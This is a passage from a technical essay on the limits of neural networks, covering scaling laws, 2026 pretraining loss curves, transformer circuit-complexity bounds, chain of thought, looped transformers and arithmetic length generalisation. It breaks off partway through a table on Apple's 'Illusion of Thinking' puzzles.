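| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | off |

Minsky and Papert's theorems were more general. Rosenblatt's machine had intermediate units, each connected to some of the inputs, but training adjusted only the weights on those units' outputs. Minsky and Papert proved that such a machine can determine whether an odd number of its inputs are on only if at least one intermediate unit is connected to every input.

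Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could compute more, but their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the research to such machines would be "sterile". This came close to the overgeneralisation that Papert had criticised in Dreyfus, though they labelled it a guess that others should test. The field lacked a good way to train hidden layers. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Networks trained this way learned exclusive-or. The 1969 theorems are still true, but they cover only networks in which training cannot change the hidden units.

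### What a large enough network can represent

Mathematicians soon proved that one hidden layer is enough for a very wide range of tasks. George Cybenko and a group led by Kurt Hornik published versions of the universal approximation theorem in 1989, and others later generalised it. Take any continuous function f of n numbers on a closed and bounded region K, and any tolerance ε greater than zero. Let σ be the formula that each hidden neuron applies to its sum, which may be any continuous function except a polynomial. Then for some finite number N of hidden neurons there is a network

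g(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

such that |f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K. The function f could, for example, turn the brightness of each pixel in a photograph into the probability that it shows a cat.

The theorem puts no useful bound on N. There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions that assign a yes or no to every combination of n yes-or-no inputs, far more than there are small networks. For most of these functions, the network must therefore grow exponentially with n. Practical tasks may need much smaller networks, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

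It also does not guarantee that training will find the weights. In the worst case, finding them is hard even for tiny networks. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed around 1990 that deciding whether a network of three threshold neurons can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete.

The theorem guarantees nothing outside K. Suppose a network matches x² closely for every x from 0 to 10. Many networks use a σ made of two straight pieces, so their output becomes a straight line far enough outside the training range. If this network's output continues at the slope it has reached at 10, it will be about 300 for an input of 20, when the right answer is 400.

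A large enough table of stored answers can also approximate any such function, and so can a symbolic system with a separate rule for each small part of the region. The theorem rules out the kind of obstacle that stopped the perceptron, but it does not explain why networks succeeded where hand-written rules failed.

### The price of a smaller error

The main evidence that networks keep improving comes from measuring how well they predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A language model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If "chocolate" gets a probability of 0.4, the error on that token is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92. The average error over many tokens is the model's loss, or log-perplexity. A lower loss means better prediction.

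For computing, a scaling law has the form

L = E + k × C^(−α),

where L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and k and α are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. E is the part of the error that no predictor can remove, because the next word is often a matter of choice and someone who likes chocolate might have written "cake". The rest, k × C^(−α), is the reducible error. This formula does contain a ceiling, since the loss can never fall below E. But a ceiling on guessing people's next words need not be a ceiling on reasoning.

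In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that α was about 0.05 when they fitted the whole error without separating out E. Some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. With α at 0.05, ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind estimated E separately, and their results imply an α of about 0.15 for the reducible part.

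| Increase in computing | Reducible error left if α = 0.05 | Reducible error left if α = 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 89% | 71% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 13% |

If a training run costs $100 million, halving the reducible error through more compute alone would cost about $100 trillion at the lower value of α, which is close to the world's annual economic output. At the higher value it would cost about $10 billion, which the largest companies can afford. Error can therefore keep falling with no known ceiling on performance, yet further reductions can become unaffordable, and small differences in α determine when that happens.

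Neither figure is a forecast, because computing keeps getting cheaper, and better training methods and data lower the whole curve. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵. An increase of less than fivefold would do little by itself, so better methods and data probably account for much of the progress since then.

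### The loss curves of 2026

Companies usually keep their models' losses secret, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, broke with this practice in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. He treats prediction and compression as equivalent. A computer can store a token in fewer bits if a model has given it a high probability, so a better predictor can compress the same data into a smaller file.

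overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of his figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities for the correct token of 37, 40 and 47 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.7, which corresponds to 50 percent.

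The measurements cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the measurements for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. The faster rate cannot last, because it would take the loss from 0.76 to zero in about five years, and the loss can reach zero only if code becomes perfectly predictable.

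Before 2026 the loss curve was nearly flat. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes how little changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The loss then fell further in a year than it had in the previous three, although anyone who saw the numbers in 2025 could reasonably have concluded that this kind of training had hit a ceiling. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up: it had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the sudden drop would be less impressive as a trend, and the earlier plateau would have come from one company's difficulties rather than from a limit of the method.

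Twelve days after OpenAI's publication, Anthropic responded with its own curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. But loss does not measure the second stage, reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese site oaoage, gives four examples with scores on a capability index, which combines the results of many tests into one scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does.

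| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Besides the gap between GPT-4o and o3, the table shows that GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The scores of three Claude models rose from 130 to 133 to 140, although their losses were nearly equal. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to work through problems in written steps, which improves their answers without lowering the loss.

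Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, show the same pattern in a larger sample. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov analysed 19 of them and estimated that capability rises by 6.9 points a year among models with equal losses. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement did not depend on better prediction. Ivanov found much the same result whether he measured loss on code or on web text. This partly addresses the concern that OpenAI's curve merely reflects more training on code, although none of the models he analysed were OpenAI's.

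The two measures also show different trends in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), capability indexes did not rise faster when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. METR's researchers hypothesize that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer, which would let scores rise while the loss stays flat. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

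Neither company's published measurements had levelled off by the end of 2026. Anthropic's include three unreleased models, and the one from November had a much lower loss and a much higher capability score than the company's best public model. This is good evidence against a ceiling at the level of today's public models, but weak evidence about whether there is a much higher one. Both companies plot loss against dates, so Raschka wants to see it plotted against computing instead. Without that plot, nobody outside the companies can tell how much computing the next improvement will take.

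### From Hinton to Altman

People who see no ceiling have made claims that vary widely in strength. Hinton remarked in 2018 that he saw no evidence of an obstacle. He was describing the evidence available then, so a ceiling discovered later would not make his remark false.

Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI, went much further in a 2014 talk. With a large dataset and a very big network, he said, "success is guaranteed". Ten years later he predicted that pretraining as people knew it "will unquestionably end", because there is only one internet to learn from. He still believed in learned systems, and in 2025 he told graduates in Toronto that AI would eventually do everything people can do, since the brain is a biological computer and a digital one should be able to do the same. OpenAI's loss curve suggests that pretraining could improve models further than he thought, although it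 could still end as he predicted.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer, gave the most detailed version in a 2020 essay, "The Scaling Hypothesis". In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, training ever larger networks will produce more sophisticated behaviour, because such behaviour is the easiest way to do well on all the data. A small model lowers its loss by learning spelling and grammar. After those easy gains, it can improve only by learning facts and, eventually, by reasoning. Sutskever later gave the example of a detective novel that ends by naming the criminal, where a model has to solve the case to predict the name.

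This explains why prediction could teach reasoning, but it also shows why a loss is hard to interpret. Suppose one token in a thousand requires reasoning, and a model raises the probability it gives the correct token in those cases from 10 percent to 90 percent. Its average loss falls by only 0.002. The same fall could come from slightly better guesses about punctuation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

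Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2024 that "there is no wall". In an essay a few months later, he estimated that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A logarithm has no upper limit, but each further gain of the same size requires ten times the resources. If one gain costs $1 billion, the next costs $10 billion. Altman argued that investment would continue because the price of using AI was falling about tenfold every year and equal gains in intelligence would bring rapidly growing economic value. His company needs investors to share this optimism, which depends on economics as well as on the scaling laws.

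### Several routes to improvement

The argument is most persuasive when it rests on more than one scaling trend. Human brains show that physical systems made of simple connected units can reason, and no known theorem prevents an artificial network from computing what a brain computes. Networks have improved steadily as developers used more resources, and they have improved in several separate ways, so one could continue when another stalled. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed, while reinforcement learning and written reasoning raised capability scores by more than 20 points. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that reinforcement learning, like pretraining, gives better results with more computing. The company had increased the computing used for reinforcement learning tenfold and was still seeing gains. A ceiling would have to block all of these routes,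 including any that nobody has found yet.

This is a strong reason to expect further progress and not to infer a general ceiling from one flat curve, but it does not establish that progress has no end. The brain is evidence that learned systems can reach the human level, but not that they can exceed it without limit, and evolution may have found designs that current training methods cannot. AlphaGo Zero surpassed the best human players, but the rules of Go let it generate unlimited practice games and check every result. New ways to improve learned systems may also become harder to find, as new rules for expert systems did.

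Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist, disputed the starting point of this argument in a 2024 paper in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research, using the title to call current neural architectures "a poor basis" for artificial general intelligence. He examined three families of modern AI systems and argued that deep networks have too many limitations for general intelligence to arise from them. In his view, the danger of the AI race lies in how people use flawed models and fail to regulate them.

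Neural networks have weaknesses that people do not share. Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as many words as a person hears and reads by the age of twenty. Most models also stop adjusting their weights once training ends, so they cannot learn permanently from mistakes they make with users. Researchers have known since 2013 that a network can misclassify a photograph after changes too small for people to notice.

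These weaknesses make learning expensive and performance unreliable, but they do not prove that learned systems have a ceiling. A critic would also have to show that more training, or a modest change of design, cannot make up for them. Developers had not removed any of the three by 2026, yet models still produced new results in mathematics. Sublime's conclusion may be right about cost, since a design that learned from as few words as a child does would presumably be much cheaper to improve.

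His title also limits the claim to current architectures, just as the 1969 theorems covered only one kind of perceptron. A better design trained on data would still be a learned system, so Sublime's argument doesn't refute the belief in learned systems. But this also makes the belief very hard to refute, because its defenders can answer any failure by pointing to a network that nobody has built yet. Proofs and experiments can test the belief only when it is stated for a particular design with specified resources.

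## What a network can compute in one pass and with written steps

The transformer is defined precisely enough that theorists can prove what it can and cannot compute. Since about 2020, they have done this for transformers with a fixed number of layers, a given numerical precision and a given number of written steps.

A shell game illustrates their results. Five cups, A to E, stand in a row, and someone repeatedly swaps the cups in two positions.

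| Swap | Order afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

The task is to read a list of swaps among five items and give the final order. This is easy for someone who takes the swaps one at a time, because they only have to remember the current order, which is one of 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders. It is much harder for a transformer that has to answer as soon as it has read the list.

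### A fixed number of stages

A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through its layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes a weighted average of information from other positions for each position, and a small network then transforms the result. The model does this for all positions at the same time. One trip through the layers, called a pass, produces one token. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 layers, and the 32B version has 64. A longer input adds more positions for the model to process in parallel, but the number of layers stays the same.

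Computer scientists study this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. The number of gates can grow polynomially with the length of the input, but the depth can't grow. Adding, multiplying and sorting numbers are all in TC⁰.

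*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proof replaces each operation in a layer, such as averaging over all positions, with a circuit of fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so the whole pass becomes a circuit of fixed depth. The theorem holds for every setting of the weights, so training cannot remove the limit.

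The main assumption is that, for an input of n tokens, the model may store each number with a multiple of log n bits, which is enough to record a position in the text. For a million tokens, log n is about 20. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys other assumptions. If the number of bits stays fixed as the input grows, a single pass can only solve problems in AC⁰, a smaller class without majority gates. Unlimited precision would allow much more, but no real computer has it.

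### Why five cups are hard

One way to follow the cups in parallel is to combine the swaps in pairs. Two neighbouring swaps make one rearrangement, two neighbouring rearrangements make another, and so on. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds, and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a long enough sequence needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform. NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with a depth proportional to log n, using gates with at most two inputs. It contains all of TC⁰.

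A cleverer method might need only a fixed number of rounds, and such shortcuts exist for some similar problems. A lamp that is initially off ends up on if its switch is flipped an odd number of times, so a circuit can count all the flips at once. Counting is not enough for cups, because the order of the swaps matters. Starting from ABCDE, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the reverse order gives CABDE. There are shortcuts for up to four cups, but nobody has found one for five.

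In 1986 David Barrington proved that a shortcut for five cups would be a shortcut for everything in NC¹. His proof represents logic as rearrangements of the cups. Suppose we have two statements, x and y, and two rearrangements, P and Q. We do P if x is true, do Q if y is true, undo P if x is true, and undo Q if y is true. If either statement is false, the cups end up where they started. If both are true, the cups can end up in a new order, which tells us that "x and y" is true. With five cups, we can use the resulting rearrangement as a step in a larger construction of the same kind, and repeat this to any depth. With four cups, everything cancels at the third level. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that any rearrangement is a series of swaps, so the result also applies to the shell game.

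A transformer that could follow five cups through every list in one pass would therefore prove that TC⁰ equals NC¹. Most experts believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains all of P.

The limit does not depend on a conjecture if the number of bits is fixed. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that the five-cup problem lies outside AC⁰. The lamp problem does too. A fixed number of bits is arguably the more realistic assumption, since most models store numbers in 16 bits or fewer.

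Experiments agree with the theory. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) trained networks on a close relative of the cup problem. Transformers needed more layers as the lists got longer, but a recurrent network, which reads one item at a time and updates a stored state, did not. The limit therefore comes from the transformer's parallel design and does not apply to learned systems in general. In *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, Petty, Merrill and Sabharwal (2026) describe the limit in terms of computer programs. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, an idealised transformer with logarithmic precision can track updates like "x = x + 5" in a single pass, but not unrestricted swaps between variables.

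### Writing down the order

Chain of thought removes this limit. After each swap, the model writes the new order of the cups, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. Each pass then only has to apply the next swap to the last order, which takes the same small amount of work however long the list is, though the number of written orders grows with the list.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much more a transformer can compute with different numbers of written steps. The last row of the table comes from other work that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

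| Written steps | If n = 1,000 | What a transformer can solve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | Little or nothing more |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | All regular languages, including five cups |
| Polynomial in n | 1,000,000 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | no bound | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

A regular language is a yes-or-no problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once. For the cups, 120 states are enough. A transformer that writes polynomially many steps cannot solve anything outside P, because each pass takes only polynomial time.

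To show that a transformer with written steps can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal have it imitate a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one cell at a time. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it just wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer adds up the moves to find the machine's current cell, then finds the token from the machine's last visit to that cell, which records the symbol there. The text contains the machine's full history, so the transformer needs no other memory. With unlimited steps, it can imitate any Turing machine this way, and so it is subject to the halting problem.

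These constructions can take a lot of computation. Merrill and Sabharwal think running a large model for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. A problem that takes n² steps needs a million passes for an input of only 1,000 tokens.

### From theorems to real models

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction relies on an idealised form of attention that developers do not use. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives similar results for ordinary attention and low precision, if the model's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

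No real model has unlimited steps, however. A model with a fixed context window, the amount of text it can process at once, can receive only a finite number of different texts. If it always picks the most probable token and never stops, it must eventually repeat itself. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for one simplified design with fixed precision and no information about word order. If that model's output never ends, it eventually repeats a single sequence in which no token appears twice.

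A model can make better use of a limited window by summarising. It writes for a while, summarises its progress, and continues from the summary alone. The window then has to hold only the working memory the problem needs, not the full history. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a 12-layer model to solve Sudoku puzzles this way, using only puzzles that take at most 4,096 written tokens. It solved 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, which take between one and nine million tokens each.

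The theorems also imply little about short inputs. There are only ten possible swaps of two cups, so a network could memorise the answers to all 1,000 lists of three swaps. It could also combine swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If each layer did one round, 28 layers would be enough for 2²⁸ (about 268 million) swaps.

Actual models do far worse than that. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, gave a model with 27 billion weights only two rearrangements of five items. The model gave the right final order in 3 of 100 cases without written steps and in 96 with them. Without them, it usually repeated the latest rearrangement as if it were the answer. The TC⁰ theorem cannot explain these failures, because a single pass could easily handle two rearrangements. The model had not learned to combine them in one pass,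 and the theorem does not cover whether training finds such procedures.

Lee also tested ten models on documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times, another form of the shell game. The models could reason in writing but not run code. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five documents right, while four other models got none. Sonnet's written reasoning grew from about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps to about 27,700 for 1,000, almost in proportion to the number of swaps, as the theory would suggest.

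Lee then asked seven of the models only to list the swaps, and had a small program combine them. All seven got every 1,000-swap document right, including models that had failed completely on their own. Because the documents had a fixed format, a purely symbolic program with a few hand-written rules for reading them could also do the task, in less than a millisecond. Five documents are a small sample, but the result suggests that the models had little trouble reading the swaps and that most failures came from combining them.

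### Looping instead of writing

A looped transformer gets more steps without writing anything. It sends its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it produces a token. Researchers call this latent reasoning, because it leaves no text for people to read.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) proves that loops can be much more efficient than written steps on problems that split into parallel parts. Tracking five cups through n rearrangements takes a number of written steps proportional to n, but only about log n loops if the model can be wide enough to combine all the pairs in each round at once. In the experiments, a looped model that had to combine 64 rearrangements scored 0.8 percent with four loops, about the same as guessing randomly among the 120 possible orders, and 100 percent with six. Combining 64 rearrangements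 in pairs also takes exactly six rounds. A model with written steps scored 0.8 percent with 16 steps and 100 percent with 32.

Each loop recomputes every position, so it takes more arithmetic than writing one token, though Xu and Sato argue that the delay for the user is similar. A model usually picks each written token partly at random, whereas the looped computation involves no chance. This difference matters because some counting problems have fast approximate solutions that rely on random samples. Under another unproved conjecture, Xu and Sato show that written steps can solve some of these problems when loops cannot.

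Looping removes the limit only if the number of loops grows with the input. A transformer that always loops eight times is a deeper transformer with a fixed number of layers, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) concludes that such looping does not let a model track a changing situation indefinitely. Loops may also be harder to train. If one written token stands for many hidden steps, the training text shows few of the intermediate results, which *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) identifies as a problem for learning. The evidence on whether trained looped models reason step by step internally is mixed, according to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026).

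### When written steps help and when they hurt

If written steps mainly supply extra stages of computation, they should help most on problems with many dependent steps. Kurtulush (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, using three small or medium-sized models from 2024. Each model answered the same questions twice, once almost immediately and once after up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning. The table shows how many percentage points the reasoning added.

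| Test | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | +68.0 | +59.9 | +53.9 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | +67.5 | +58.6 | +55.4 |
| Knowledge in 57 subjects (MMLU) | +4.6 | +2.5 | +2.4 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.0 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Short Python programs (HumanEval) | −28.7 | +9.1 | +23.2 |

Written reasoning also helped more on longer problems. On competition maths, the largest model's immediate answers were right 45.5 percent of the time when the problem contained one equation, but 15.4 percent when it contained seven or more. With written reasoning, its score fell only from 88.3 to 82.7 percent. The gains stayed about as large when Kurtulush used school maths problems with new names and numbers, so memorised answers do not explain them.

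This is consistent with a limit on how much serial work a single pass can do, but it does not test the theorems. Most school maths problems in the set take two to eight steps, far fewer than the models' 28 to 64 layers. The theorem that inspired the study guarantees failure only for prompts so long that the number of tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits. Kurtulush accepts this, and also that the results could simply reflect the extra computing that written reasoning uses. The large loss on Python programs remains unexplained. It affected only the smallest model, and the "immediate" condition for that task allowed 256 tokens because a program cannot fit in a few words.

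Measured gains also depend on whether the model reasons in writing even when asked for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. They therefore began the answer for the model and cut off its output after a few words. The most accurate of their 36 models gained 2.7 points from written reasoning by the usual comparison and 16.0 points by the stricter one. Kurtulush's limit of 32 tokens on most tests largely avoids this problem.

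Reasoning can also make newer models worse at simple tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9 percent without reasoning and 81.9 percent with it when the prompt included one worked example. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) finds that reasoning helps on tasks that reward computation but can hurt on tasks that mainly reward recognising a pattern.

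Written steps can also help a model correct its mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports that, on a set of competition maths problems, models trained to reason still reached the right answer in 40.8 percent of the attempts in which the researchers detected a mistake, compared with 17.8 percent for ordinary models. The theorems do not capture this benefit because they assume the transformer carries out every step correctly.

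## Whether training finds the exact rule

Even if suitable weights exist, training may find other weights that give the right answers in familiar cases without following the underlying rule. Critics of neural networks have raised this objection since the 1980s.

### Dogs chase cats

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this property because it builds both sentences from the same symbols with the same rule. A neural network might learn one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could be built to imitate a symbolic system, but thought that the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

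Gary Marcus made a related argument in 1998 about cases outside the training range. Suppose a network has to copy a four-digit binary number, with one input and one output for each digit. Every training example is even, such as 0110 or 1010, so the last digit is always 0. Most people would infer the rule "copy the number" and answer 1111 with 1111, but the network answers 1110. Its last output should have been 0 in every example, so training pushed that output towards 0. The weights from the last input never changed, because that input was always 0. Training on more even numbers would not help. Transformers are less exposed to this problem because they use the same weights at every position.

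By 2025 networks had become much more systematic. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that systematic behaviour is therefore no longer good evidence that human minds use symbols. Language models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many primes. About 67 percent of the sentences produced by GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training data. The improvement came partly from scale and partly from meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks with different rules and so gets better at learning new ones.

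Griffiths and colleagues concede that these networks learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, such as language and program code. New designs alone had not been enough to produce systematic behaviour, and even training on perfectly systematic data had often failed. They add that people also grow up surrounded by symbolic systems. In their view, symbols describe the problems that minds and networks have to solve, and networks may describe how both solve them.

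This answers the claim that networks cannot behave systematically, but it is a weaker answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for a design that guarantees systematic behaviour. A network that became systematic through training on trillions of words can still behave unsystematically. Griffiths and colleagues note that a misspelling or unusual capitalisation can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous request.

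### Carrying the one

Length generalisation means success on problems longer than any seen in training. Addition is a common test because its rule is the same for numbers of any length. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example 9999 + 0001. The last column adds up to 10, so it produces a carry. Each of the other columns adds up to 9, so the carry raises it to 10 and produces another carry. The first digit of the answer, 10000, therefore depends on the last digits of the numbers being added.

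A language model normally writes the leftmost digit of an answer first, before it has written anything about the carries. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) explains that reversing the digits makes the task easier, because each carry then goes to the next digit the model writes.

Long carries are also rare in random examples. A column's carry depends on the columns to its right only if its own two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens one time in ten. Suppose a network computes each digit from its own column and the three to its right, ignoring any carry from further away. It would get more than 99 percent of random ten-digit sums right, and about 96 percent of hundred-digit sums, but it would always get 9999 + 0001 wrong. Training on random examples therefore does little to replace the shortcut with the exact rule.

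Real networks seem to learn shortcuts too. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) cites evidence that language models do arithmetic with rules of thumb for particular ranges of numbers and have no dedicated mechanism for carries. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) is more favourable, describing small transformers that learn five-digit addition by combining the steps people use, such as adding two digits and passing on a carry. But the transformers learned each digit of the answer independently, so there is no reason to expect them to handle a sixth column.

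In a typical test, *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trains networks on binary sums with fewer than 20 digits and tests them on sums with 20 to 60. Ordinary transformers struggle with this unless the input includes labels showing which digits line up. Networks can also struggle with longer sums when they don't have to carry. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) trained Mamba, a model that is not a transformer, until it was perfect on five-digit sums. It had little success with longer ones, even when it only had to copy the two numbers into a command for a calculator.

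Multi-digit addition is in TC⁰, so the known bound on a single pass does not rule out computing it with a transformer that has a fixed number of layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes too far in stating that such a transformer cannot do it. The paper's distinction between average and worst-case error is more useful. Changing one digit can change every digit of a sum, so a network may be nearly perfect on average and still fail completely on particular sums.

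### What the 2025 proof covers

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that training can find a rule that works on problems much longer than the training examples. Their theorem is about chains of updates, not addition. The transformer writes down the new state after each update, as it could in the shell game.

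In some tasks, updates work like turns of a dial, and exactly one instruction leads from any position to any other. When updates work this way, a transformer trained only on chains of one and two updates can handle chains of up to roughly dᶜ updates, where d is the number of different tokens in its vocabulary and c is a constant between 0 and 1. If d were 10,000 and c were 0.5, that would be about 100 updates.

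The result is weaker for rearrangements, such as following one cup among five, where the transformer generalises only to a fixed multiple of the training length. At each step it has to find the right instruction in the list. On a dial with six positions, only "turn three clicks" leads from position 2 to position 5. With five cups, 24 of the 120 possible rearrangements move a cup from position 2 to position 5, so other instructions can look like the right one and draw attention away from it. Huang and colleagues show that self-training helps. The model trains on its own solutions, and each round doubles the length of the problems it can solve, up to a maximum of d.

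Earlier theorems showed that suitable weights exist, and this one shows that a standard training method can find them. But Huang and colleagues proved this for the dial task, using a single-layer transformer with most of its attention weights fixed at zero and its parts trained in separate stages. Their proof shows that a transformer can learn a rule that extends to longer problems. It does not show that any commercial model has learned one.

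### One error in a thousand

The theorem is about the accuracy of each step when all the earlier answers are right. But a model working alone builds on its own earlier answers, including any wrong ones. If each step is right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
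| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | almost 0 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | almost 0 |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

If a model gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, its chance of getting 1,000 steps right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. At 99.99 percent per step, the chance is about 90 percent, so a small improvement per step can make a long task feasible.

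Checking has the same effect. If a checker catches nine out of ten errors and the model retries those steps, the error rate falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent. This requires only about one extra attempt per 1,000 steps, plus the checking. Checking works well when errors are easy to recognise, as with an illegal move in a puzzle. Retrying does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time or if the checker tends to miss the same errors the model makes.

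### The Illusion of Thinking

In the best-known test of long reasoning, Apple researchers gave models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*).

| Puzzle | Task | Shortest solution | Where accuracy collapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
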